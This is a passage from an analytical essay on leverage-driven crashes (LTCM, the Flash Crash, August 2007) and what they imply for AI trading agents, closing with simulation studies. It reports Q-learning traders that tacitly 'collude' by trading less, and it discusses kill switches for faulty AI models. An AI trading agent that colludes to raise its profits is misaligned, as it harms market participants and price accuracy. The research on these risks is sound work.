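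The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), which John Meriwether founded in 1994, bet mainly that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. These gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to increase its profits. At the end of 1997, it returned $2.7 billion to its investors without reducing its positions. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US President's Working Group on Financial Markets, puts the fund's assets at over $125 billion at the end of August 1998. That was more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year.

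On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped payments on its debt. Investors around the world rushed into safe assets they could easily sell, and the gaps widened. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital and assets worth more than 50 times as much. It couldn't sell quickly without adding to its own losses, because in a few futures markets it held well over a tenth of all outstanding contracts.

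LTCM had planned for higher margins. Brunnermeier and Pedersen report that it expected the margin on top-rated commercial mortgages to rise from 2% to 10% in a severe crisis, which would cut the position that each dollar supports by four fifths. It had therefore negotiated loans with margins fixed for several weeks. Other firms with similar trades did face higher margins. But LTCM's lenders could still dispute what its collateral was worth and claim more, which had much the same effect as a higher margin. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that by 21 September many of them were trying to value positions at what a forced sale might fetch, so that they could claim more collateral.

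The fund had relied on diversification across many markets. William McDonough, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that it had "failed them utterly" (McDonough 1998). The model predicts that many markets will move together when they share the same financially stretched traders, but Russia's default also frightened investors everywhere, and that alone could have caused much of the joint movement.

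Convertible bonds help to separate the two explanations. These are company bonds that the holder can exchange for shares. Their value can be estimated from the prices of other securities, which provides a reasonably independent benchmark for their market price. Mitchell, Pedersen and Pulvino (2007) found in *Slow Moving Capital* that LTCM's forced sales pushed down the prices of convertibles, which caused losses at other hedge funds and made them sell too. The discount to theoretical value, which measures the decoupling, reached more than 4% and took several months to return to normal, though overall fundamentals had changed little.

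On 23 September, 14 banks and brokerage firms put about $3.6 billion into LTCM for a 90% stake. According to CNN Money (1998), none of the creditors really wanted to pay, but they all dreaded a bankruptcy. McDonough had feared a "vicious cycle" in which more than 75 counterparties closed out their trades at once, credit spreads widened and others had to liquidate too. The rescue prevented that, so nobody knows how large the full spiral would have been. Markets remained under strain for weeks. The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation for central banks, judged that "massive deleveraging" had helped to dry up liquidity in a wide range of markets in the last quarter of the year (BIS (1999)).

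*Hedge Funds and Financial Stability* (Alquist and Lewis, 2025), a review published by the hedge funds' trade group, the Managed Funds Association, calls LTCM's near-collapse an isolated case. A single fund of that size and leverage may well be unusual, but the spiral in convertible bonds happened again in 2005 and, far more severely, in 2008.

### What carries over to AI agents

The loss spiral follows from the loan contract, so it applies to any borrower. An AI agent with $10 million of equity and a 20% margin has to sell $10 million of assets after a 5% fall, just as a human trader does. The evidence that such sales move prices comes from funds run by people, but it extends to agents if they borrow on similar terms. The margin spiral is harder to extend because it depends on what the lender knows. A lending agent that sets margins from a price feed is like the model's uninformed financier,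 who may raise margins as prices fall. A lending agent that can find out who is selling and why may lower them instead and stop the spiral. The model gives opposite predictions for these two designs, and both are plausible. LTCM's fixed credit terms also suggest that agents would lose a useful delay by renegotiating credit every minute, though that is an inference from one case.

**Collateral.** The 2008 financial crisis offers a close parallel to a chain of AI agents. Hedge funds borrowed from investment banks, which passed the funds' securities on to other lenders as collateral for their own borrowing. *Arbitrage Crashes and the Speed of Capital* (Mitchell and Pulvino, 2009) describes what happened when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. A typical fund held a convertible bond and had sold the company's shares short, so its overall risk was small. The lender at the end of the chain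 held only the bond, which was several times as volatile as the two positions combined. These lenders quickly sold their bonds, prices dropped, and lenders to other banks withdrew credit. An AI agent that lends against one piece of another agent's position could make the same mistake. This is an analogy, but the 2008 failure is well documented and didn't depend on human panic.

**Prepaid budgets.** An agent that can spend only what its owner has prepaid is like a trader facing a 100% margin requirement. Falling prices never force it to sell to repay a loan, but it can still run out of money, and its owner can cut its budget after a loss. Suppose ten agents each have $1,000 to buy computing time, and every owner halves the budget after prices fall by 5%. Demand falls by $5,000, much as if a lender had raised margins. This is only a loose analogy, because no creditor can demand more collateral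 and the result would usually be fewer purchases rather than forced sales.

**Market-making agents.** The speculators in the model are market makers, and real market makers have run out of money at the same time. By the end of 19 October 1987, 13 specialist units on the New York Stock Exchange had no buying power left, according to a report by the US securities regulator that Brunnermeier and Pedersen quote. Automated market makers also withdrew in May 2010. Market-making AI agents with the same lenders, or with similarly thin capital, should be exposed to the same squeeze. Even agents with plenty of cash might withdraw together if they share an underlying AI model and misread the same event. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model doesn't cover this kind of correlated error, and the 1987 case isn't evidence for it.

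### Could agents without debt break the spiral?

The main objection to applying this theory to AI agents is that many of them may not borrow at all. An agent with cash could buy when forced sales push the price below value. In the worked example, the trader had to sell $10 million after the first fall. If unlevered agents bought all of it at the going price, there would be no second fall and k would be zero. This matches the model, in which the price stays at fundamental value as long as speculators have capital to spare.

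Research on slow-moving capital accepts this logic but finds that the buyers often come late. In early 2005, after a year of low returns, investors withdrew more than 20% of their money from convertible bond funds in a single quarter. The funds sold, and by May the typical bond traded 2.7% below its theoretical value. Mutual funds that held convertibles and could not borrow looked like natural buyers, but Mitchell and colleagues show that they also faced withdrawals and were forced to sell. Of 27 hedge funds that were free to move money between strategies, more than half had reduced their holdings by the third quarter of 2006. Some may have been waiting for prices to fall further.

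The discounts were much larger in 2008, when the banks that financed the funds lost their own funding. *Convertible Debt Arbitrage Crashes Revisited* treats this as a plausibly exogenous shock, one that began with the lenders' troubles and had little to do with the bonds. Funds leveraged between 3:1 and 5:1 suddenly had to finance their positions without loans, so they sold. On 4 December, the median discount in Mitchell and Pulvino's sample reached 13.7%, and it took well over a year to begin returning to normal. Investors who had cash and no debt were slow to buy the bonds.

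Those discounts depend on a pricing model, but one bond was visibly underpriced without one. In November 2008, Merrill Lynch offered a client's Priceline bonds at $166.56 per $100 of face value. The holder could exchange each $100 of face value for shares worth $167.56, and would be repaid at maturity if the shares collapsed. The exchange took about a month, and the seller apparently couldn't wait. Any Priceline shareholder could have sold their shares and bought the bonds, keeping the same upside and gaining protection against a fall.

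How much AI agents could speed up such purchases depends on what was holding people back. *Asset Price Dynamics with Slow-Moving Capital* (Duffie, 2010) cites research showing that shares removed from the S&P 500 index fell by about 14% between the announcement and the removal, then recovered within 60 days. Duffie attributes many such delays to inattentive investors, and expects them to shrink as more people learn of the opportunity. An agent that watches every price all day should help here. It would help less where the delay came from finding new capital, which can take months in catastrophe insurance. LTCM had a willing buyer in Warren Buffett, whose group offered $250 million for the fund and another $3.75 billion of new capital. The offer came five weeks after Russia's default and lapsed within hours, reportedly for legal reasons, according to *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*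 (Fleming and Liu, 2013). An agent's owner may likewise need to approve a purchase or add to its budget, and may withdraw money after a loss, as the mutual funds' investors did.

Buyers also have to be fast compared with the sellers. Duffie notes that new capital reaches an electronic stock market within fractions of a second. Most of a fall happens over about ten rounds of forced selling, which take about ten days when lenders make margin calls once a day, but only about one second if agents complete a round every tenth of a second.

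## Records of past crashes: machines trading with machines

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour, in markets where programs already did much of the trading. No news about companies or the economy explained the move. The Flash Crash is the best-documented case of automated selling outpacing demand, because regulators could later see every futures trade and the accounts behind it.

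### The Flash Crash minute by minute

The crash centred on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Each contract was worth about $55,000. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, the US futures and securities regulators, reconstructed the day in a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) analyses the E-mini trades account by account.

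At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Prices had been falling all day, volatility was unusually high and buyers were becoming scarce. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished selling in about 20 minutes. According to the joint report, the same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using several programs and some manual trading.

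Between 2:32 and 2:41, high-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought many of the contracts. The arbitrageurs also sold the matching shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that holds the S&P 500, and their sales spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

**From 2:41 to 2:45,** the E-mini fell by about 3%. High-frequency traders, who had been adding to their positions, sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce them.

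Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, but their combined position grew by only about 200 contracts. They were mostly trading with one another, which the joint report called "hot-potato" volume. The price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At **2:45:28**, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds.

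When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the E-mini steadied and began to rise. According to the joint report, it was nearly back at its earlier level by 3:08, while Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, date the full recovery to 2:55.

Shares reached their low slightly later than the futures. The Dow Jones index was down 3.9% for the day at 2:42 and 9.16% at 2:47, according to SEC testimony. Some individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Many firms had switched off their automated quoting, so market orders traded against one-cent placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

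### Who traded with whom

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. Nobody in that market has a formal duty to quote prices, so they sorted the accounts by behaviour. They classed an account as an intermediary if it traded regularly from 3 to 5 May but kept its position small relative to its volume, both during the day and at the close. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders.

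| Type of account | How it traded | Accounts on 6 May | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | 16 | 28.6% |
| Market makers | The other intermediaries | 179 | 9.0% |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,263 | 12.0% |
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of their own volume | 1,276 | 10.0% |
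| Opportunistic traders | Slower moves in and out, including arbitrage | 5,808 | 40.1% |
| Small traders | Fewer than 10 contracts | 6,880 | 0.3% |

While the price was falling, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, and market makers never held more than 1,500. Even at those maximums, the two groups could have absorbed only about a sixth of the gap. Opportunistic traders took most of the rest, probably because many were selling shares at the same time and so carried little risk. This fits the theory that liquidity runs out when sales exceed what intermediaries can hold. However, the high-frequency traders and market makers stopped at their usual position sizes, and the data do not show whether they were short of money.

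Kirilenko and colleagues also measured, second by second, how each group's position changed with the price. During the fall, much as on the three previous days, high-frequency traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in the seconds when it fell, and they soon brought their positions back towards zero. Market makers normally did the opposite, buying as the price dipped, but this changed during the crash.

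The high-frequency programs could therefore take part in a crash without behaving unusually. On an ordinary day, an account that buys 100 contracts and sells them a few seconds later links a seller to a buyer who arrives slightly later. On 6 May that buyer often wasn't there, and the same quick resale put the contracts back on a market that was already short of buyers.

High-frequency traders' speed also had an effect on ordinary days. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34% of all sales that filled an existing bid, but 55% of such sales among the last 100 contracts before the best bid dropped. They often used up the last buy orders at a price. On 6 May the shares were 26% and 39%. These figures show good timing, but not how far the price would have fallen without these traders. Kirilenko and colleagues decline to draw causal conclusions from the regressions, because positions and prices affect each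 other within the same second.

### How volume misled the selling program

A program that sells a fixed share of trading volume sells faster when volume rises. This is usually sensible, because high volume should mean many buyers, so a large seller can go faster without moving the price much. The rule fails when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, since each transfer adds to volume but nobody new has agreed to hold the contracts.

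In the 14 seconds before the pause, high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their positions. Under the 9% rule, that volume would have required the sale of another 2,430 contracts in the next minute, about 12 times as many as those traders had added.

The program's own sales were also part of the volume it measured. Suppose each contract it sells changes hands n times, counting the first sale. If the program always sells 9% of the last minute's volume, each extra contract it sells leads it to sell 0.09n more in the next minute, so the loop gain, k, is 0.09n.

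- If each contract goes straight to a lasting owner (n = 1), k is 0.09 and the program settles at about 4,900 contracts a minute.
- If each contract changes hands six times, k is 0.54 and the program settles at about 9,800 a minute, although the number of lasting buyers is the same.
- At 12 times, k is 1.08, and sales would keep accelerating until the whole order was done.

Nobody has published n for Waddell & Reed's contracts, so these numbers only illustrate the rule. According to the joint report, the program sped up as volume rose, before the market had absorbed what it had already sold. But it also seems to have fallen behind its target of 9 per cent of volume. By the report's figures, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the four minutes from 2:41, about a third of the total, so the total was about 420,000. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, more than the 35,000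 contracts the program sold in the whole 13 minutes before the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues, citing work by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, report that about half of the program's orders were limit orders. This may be one reason it fell behind, because a limit order to sell sets a minimum price and may have to wait for a buyer.

The record supports the claim that volume stopped being a good measure of willing buyers, and that a program guided only by volume kept selling when it should have slowed down. It does not support the broader popular story that the program sold contracts faster and faster. The crash is still the clearest recorded case of market activity becoming an unreliable signal. A price limit, or a count of how many contracts had reached lasting owners, could have signaled the program to pause. Only the price limit was practical, because traders cannot see who is behind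 an order. Researchers have since tried to detect such conditions from the balance of buying and selling, using measures of "order-flow toxicity".

### Disputes over the cause

The joint report attributes the crash to a nervous market and a very large order executed badly. Aldrich and colleagues studied every change in the order book, millisecond by millisecond, and found the data consistent with this explanation. They also built a simulation in which the chance of a flash crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower traders who buy on fundamentals.

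One objection is that big orders are common. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like the seller may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. Few of those can have been this big, though, since this program produced the largest change in any E-mini trader's daily position that year. Another objection is that the order accounted for only about 1.5% of the day's volume, but volume did not measure buying capacity that afternoon. The order was for 75,000 contracts, and intermediaries were willing to hold only a few thousand.

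Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give others a false impression of supply or demand. In April 2015, the CFTC charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded on his own in London, with spoofing the E-mini for years, including on 6 May 2010. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015), Sarao's program typically placed four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the best offer. If the best offer was 1,120, for example, the orders might start at 1,121. They were close enough for everyone to see but too far away to trade, and the program moved them whenever the price moved. On the days that the regulator examined, Sarao cancelled more than 99% of these orders.

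Many trading programs compare the total size of visible buy and sell orders, and may sell when the sell side is much larger, since this can signal that the price is about to drop. Sarao's false sell orders could therefore cause a real fall, and he could profit by trading around it. At times, his orders made up as much as 40% of the sell side of the book. On 6 May, his program ran continuously for over two hours before the plunge and, by the CFTC's estimate, put close to $200 million of pressure on the price.

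Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016 and, in a proposed settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. The CFTC alleged only that he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found little or no relationship between order imbalances far from the best price and later price changes, and judged it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They concede that if some programs looked for signals that deep in the order book and withdrew because of them, nobody could rule out the effect afterwards. Sarao probably mattered less than the large order, but his case shows that false information aimed at programs can be profitable for years.

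**Broken links between markets.** A large seller in one market can normally reach buyers in others through arbitrageurs, who buy in the seller's market and sell elsewhere. When these links break, the seller can reach only local buyers. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) describes evidence that the links weakened seconds before the plunge. Prices for the same thing on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart, both for the S&P 500 and for 31 of the hardest-hit shares.

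According to Yueshen's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, in INSEAD Knowledge, the E-mini recovered more slowly than the SPY, and when the gap was widest, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than the SPY's selling price. Waddell & Reed sold most of its contracts after the links broke. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the order's value.

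According to the joint report, by contrast, arbitrage worked well enough to carry the fall from futures into shares. Both accounts may be right, because the report follows the market over minutes, while Menkveld and Yueshen look at fractions of a second. In their published paper, *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen call the evidence "suggestive". Prices that drift apart just before a plunge could be a cause of it or an early result of whatever else was making traders pull back.

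**Late records.** Aldrich and colleagues found that some reports of SPY trades reached the public feed later and later from about the time the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label these trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Programs that read the feed may have mistaken old prices for current ones, found them inconsistent with other data and stopped trading. Or the rush of trading may simply have overwhelmed the people and systems that reported it. Aldrich and colleagues describe their observations as preliminary and don't choose between the two explanations.

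These explanations are compatible, and most of the disagreement is about what triggered the crash in an already fragile market. The case for the large order is the strongest, because the trades are on record and their size far exceeded what intermediaries would hold. However, the record cannot show what would have happened that afternoon if one of the proposed causes had been absent.

### Two other cases: August 2007 and October 2014

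The trouble in August 2007 came from funds that held similar portfolios, whereas in the Flash Crash one large seller set off a reaction among programs built for different purposes. Many quantitative hedge funds used statistical models to buy shares that looked cheap and bet against an equal amount of shares that looked expensive, so that market-wide moves would cancel out. Several of these funds suffered huge losses in the week of 6 August.

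In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy similar to the funds' own, because they could not see the funds' holdings. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and bet against the winners. Without borrowing, it lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in share prices cannot explain how the losses began. Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund had sold its portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on credit investments. Its trades would have hurt every fund with similar positions and led some of them to sell too, in a liquidity spiral. The Friday rebound fits this account, since prices should recover once forced sales stop, but it came too late to help funds that had already closed their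 positions.

Khandani and Lo call this a hypothesis because it rests on simulated returns rather than fund records. If it is right, similar data and methods were enough to lead the funds to similar portfolios, without any copying or shared software, and few of the funds could tell how crowded their trades were. This is a closer precedent than the Flash Crash for the worry about AI agents that share models.

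On 15 October 2014, US government bond prices jumped and then fell back. The yield on the 10-year Treasury dropped by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. Five US agencies investigated in a joint staff report, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but the agencies found no clear cause for the move in those 12 minutes and no single large order like Waddell & Reed's.

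Firms that trade with their own money, mostly by automated means, did more than half of the trading during the move. They kept quoting prices but for smaller amounts, while bank dealers quoted wider gaps between buying and selling prices and sometimes stopped offering to sell. Volume was still very high. The agencies also found more "self-trading", in which one firm is on both sides of a trade, often because two of its programs happen to trade with each other. Such a trade adds to volume without changing the firm's position, so the lesson about volume also applies to October 2014, in a market with no 9% rule. The episode also suggests that a market can become fragile while its automated traders are still active.

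### Narrow rules and quick recoveries

These programs all followed narrow rules. Waddell & Reed's program had one target, and the high-frequency accounts kept their positions near zero. An AI agent with the same sell order could notice that the price was falling without news, look for an explanation and postpone the sale. It could also find a plausible but wrong explanation and sell everything at once. The trading records contain neither behaviour, so they cannot show which would be more common.

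The records also show little about why the programs acted as they did. Kirilenko and colleagues saw completed trades but not the orders that traders placed and withdrew. Aldrich and colleagues had the order book but no access to the algorithms or the data each one used. A program that stopped buying at 2:44 might have reached a position limit, detected a bad data feed or followed a person's instruction to switch off. For AI agents, each of these causes would need a different remedy.

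The quick recoveries also limit the evidence. In 2010 and 2014, prices were close to their earlier levels within minutes, so these cases are evidence of amplification but not of decoupling. Investors who had their own view of what shares were worth came back and bought. These cases don't show what would happen if most potential buyers were agents that based their valuations on those of other agents. The longest episode, in August 2007, lasted about a week and involved funds whose managers could intervene at any time.

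A handful of crashes also cannot show how often such events occur. The same high-frequency accounts traded without incident on 3, 4 and 5 May, and as far as Kirilenko and colleagues could measure, they traded in much the same way as on 6 May, the day of the crash.

### Do trading halts work?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the usual evidence for trading halts. The exchange's safeguard, Stop Logic, detects chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about 0.6% at the time, trading stops for five seconds, during which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

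The price stopped falling when the pause came and rose after it. But Aldrich and colleagues note that the change in how the feed labelled late trades came shortly after the pause, and that either could have brought buyers back. The pause may also have been necessary for the change. Five seconds is too short for most people to study a market and decide to buy, so the first new orders probably came from programs or from people who were already ready to buy. If the pause worked, it probably did so by letting buy orders collect before any more sales could go through.

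The pause covered only one contract. Trading in individual shares continued, and some of the worst prices came after the pause. The market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a fall of at least 10%. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. Within months, the SEC and the exchanges introduced halts for single stocks. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the first version, in which a 10% move within five minutes stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes.

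A later version of these halts was tested most severely on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a rout in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The funds were affected most. A fund's price normally stays near the value of its holdings because arbitrageurs buy the fund and sell the holdings when the fund gets too cheap. That morning many of the holdings had stopped trading or not yet opened, so arbitrageurs could neither value the funds reliably nor protect themselves against further losses. Some funds traded far below the value of their holdings. The halts were meant to restore order in each security, but they had helped to break the links between securities. Menkveld and Yueshen blame the same weakness for the Flash Crash.

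China had a worse experience with a rule that took effect in January 2016. The rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell by 7%. The index hit both limits on the first trading day, 4 January. On 7 January, it hit both within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening, explaining that the limits had drawn prices towards them. Once the index was down 5%, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who might need cash had a reason to sell at once. This is the kind of run that Danielsson and Uthemann model, with investors in this case trying to sell before the market closed. Worries about the economy and the currency also contributed to the falls, and the index dropped by about 5% again on 11 January, after the rule had been suspended.

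Halts therefore seem to work best when they are brief, come with little warning and cover closely related markets together, though this judgement rests on very few cases, with different causes and no comparison group. Traders that react in milliseconds would worsen the problem seen in China if they knew the thresholds, because they could all sell in the last moments before a halt. The reason for a halt would still be to give buyers time to arrive.

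### Kill switches for faulty AI models

In June 2026, Breeden raised market-wide kill switches as a question for research, but did not propose a rule. The switches would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also asked whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy goals, which might make a switch less necessary.

Halting trading for everyone requires only a price and a threshold, but switching off a particular model requires someone to know which orders come from it and to decide that it is faulty while prices are still moving. In May 2010 it would have been hard to identify a culprit. Waddell & Reed's program followed its users' instructions, and the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had all week. Sarao was using his program to break the law, but prosecutors didn't charge him until five years later.

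Switching off the wrong programs could also deepen a fall. On 6 May, high-frequency traders accounted for about 30% of the contracts bought through resting orders at the best bid, and market makers for another 12%. A switch that disabled both groups would have stopped their selling, but also removed more than two fifths of that buying. If many firms' agents ran on one underlying model, a single switch might disable sellers, buyers and the agents that hedge existing positions at once. A workable switch might therefore need to stop an agent from opening new positions while still letting it reduce risk, or be combined with a trading halt for everyone else.

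Past crashes cannot settle these design questions, because no regulator has used such a switch on a market full of AI agents. The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are jointly experimenting with simulations instead, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding.

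## Laboratory experiments with AI traders

Trading records show what programs did during a crash but rarely why. In a simulated market, researchers can set the asset's true value, inspect how each agent reached its decision, and rerun the same market many times. They have mostly tested reinforcement learners, which start with no knowledge and learn from their own profits and losses, and large language models, which read a description of the market and reason about it in text.

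The reinforcement learners in these experiments use Q-learning, as the single learning trader in Banerjee and Szydlowski's model does. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, the program's current estimate of what that action pays in that situation. After each payoff, the program updates the cell it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × payoff.

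The learning rate α is the weight the program gives to its latest experience. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 1.50 drops to 1.35 after a payoff of zero. Where actions affect later rounds, the program adds the estimated value of the situation that follows to the payoff. The program usually exploits, taking the action with the highest Q-value. Sometimes it explores by acting at random, but less and less often as training goes on.

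A language model has no such table. It works from its training and the prompt, which may include a record of earlier rounds. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in these experiments, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### A run on a fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, put both kinds of agent into the same game. Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund, and 30 of them must decide at the same time whether to redeem it now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so staying pays

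2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where W is the number who redeem and θ, between 0.4 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do. Below θ = 0.5, everyone should redeem. Above about 0.77, everyone should stay whatever the others do. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone redeems and one in which everyone stays.

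The Q-learners observed only θ and their own payoffs, and trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 separate runs. The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528. Each copy made one decision from a prompt that stated the payoff formula and all its values. Anand and colleagues repeated the exercise three times.

Both the Q-learners and the language models behaved as theory predicts when θ was low or high. In the middle range, the Q-learners all switched from redeeming to staying at the same point, about θ = 0.56, where an investor would be indifferent if every other investor tossed a coin. The language models disagreed with one another at θ = 0.55. Some stayed because they expected the others to stay. Others redeemed because they expected redemptions, thought the other investors were equally likely to redeem or stay, or wanted to avoid the worst case. Anand and colleagues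 had used identical prompts and set the models' randomness to zero. They attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs, which were enough to make a model follow a different but still reasonable argument.

**Default risk.** In a second version, θ is the probability that the fund pays out. Investors who stay share a return of 2 per unit if it does and get nothing otherwise. The average payoff is the same as before, so a risk-neutral investor should behave the same way. The language models barely changed their behavior, because they compared expected values. The Q-learners redeemed far more, even when θ was above 0.77, where redeeming always has the lower average payoff.

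This results from the update rule. Suppose θ is 0.8, nobody redeems, and a program correctly values staying at 1.6. Five defaults in a row would reduce its estimate to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. With a one-in-five chance of default, the chance that any given five episodes all end in default is about 1 in 3,000, so such a streak is likely at some point in a long training run. The program then redeems, and it receives the payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate only when it explores, which it does in fewer than 1% of episodes by the end of training. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never again sat even on a cold one. The fund also defaults for everyone at once, so the programs' estimates drop together and their errors are correlated, even though they learn separately and never communicate.

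Slower learning delayed the drift towards redeeming but did not remove its cause. At θ = 0.8, programs first learned to stay and then switched to redeeming, sooner when the learning rate α was higher. Reducing losses helped more than slowing learning. When investors who stayed recovered 0.75 in a default instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which programs stopped redeeming fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. In a variant where all 50 investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, that point rose from about 0.85 to 0.95.

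Giving each language model its own private estimate of θ, accurate to within 0.05, led them all to reason that others would redeem below some cutoff, and the share redeeming closely matched theory. Danielsson and Uthemann's run model relies on the same kind of reasoning. At this noise level, the Q-learners redeemed more than theory predicts, though some still stayed.

In this game, the Q-learners are more dangerous to a fund than the language models, but the language models are harder to predict. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the European Central Bank by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), calls the Q-learners' rush to redeem a "lose-lose" outcome because it hurts the Q-learners themselves as well. The language models decide once and never see anyone else redeem, so the game cannot show whether a run among them would accelerate. Testing that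 would require many rounds in which the remaining investors learn of earlier redemptions.

### Learning to trade less

A similar learning bias can raise traders' profits. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which a few speculators know what an asset is worth. They trade with a market maker who sets the price, noise traders whose orders are random, and investors who respond to the price but ignore information about value. Each speculator is a Q-learning program that remembers only the previous period's price and value. The programs use the same algorithm and settings, and cannot communicate.

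Speculators can earn more if they all trade less. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67 and each earns about $1,110. If they buy only 250 shares each, the price stops at $105 and each earns $1,250. But if one buys 375 while the other still buys 250, the first earns about $1,410 and the second about $940. Each therefore has a reason to buy more than 250, which is why regulators have assumed that people need to communicate to collude.

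The programs still earned more than competitive profits, through two mechanisms. The first is a price-trigger strategy, which they learned when there was little random trading and many investors ignored information. All the programs trade cautiously until the price moves far from the level that cautious trading would produce, which suggests that one of them has traded more. They then all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profits. The prospect of this punishment makes it unprofitable for any program to abandon cautious trading on its own.

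When there is a lot of random trading, speculators can infer little from a price move about what the others did, so the threat fails. The programs still held back because of how they had learned. A large trade earns a lot when the noise traders happen to push the price the right way, and loses a lot when they don't. After a bad loss, the program may stop making large trades and never find out that they are profitable on average. After a lucky gain, it keeps making them, so later results average the luck away. Over time, bad luck therefore leads the programs to abandon large trades.

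In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein calls the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning-bias mechanism "artificial stupidity". In the chart Goldstein reproduces, profits are above the competitive level when noise is low or high, but not in between. Which mechanism is at work matters to a regulator because less noise strengthens price triggers but weakens the learning bias.

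Either way, the price reflects less of what the speculators know. In the example, it stops $5 short of the true value instead of $3.33. If that continued period after period, the result would be decoupling, but it would not look like a crisis because nobody would be selling in a panic.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the Wharton paper itself says there was no agreement, communication or intent. The objection is reasonable and may matter in court, but the effect on prices is the same whatever the behavior is called.

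It is less clear how far the result extends beyond identical programs. Dou and colleagues say that using the same algorithm helps collusion but isn't strictly necessary. They also argue that no speculator would switch to a better algorithm, since the others would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This second claim seems too strong, because a firm that expected to profit for a few months before its rivals caught up would have good reason to switch, just as the speculator in the example has good reason to buy 375 shares.

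### Inflating a price and selling out

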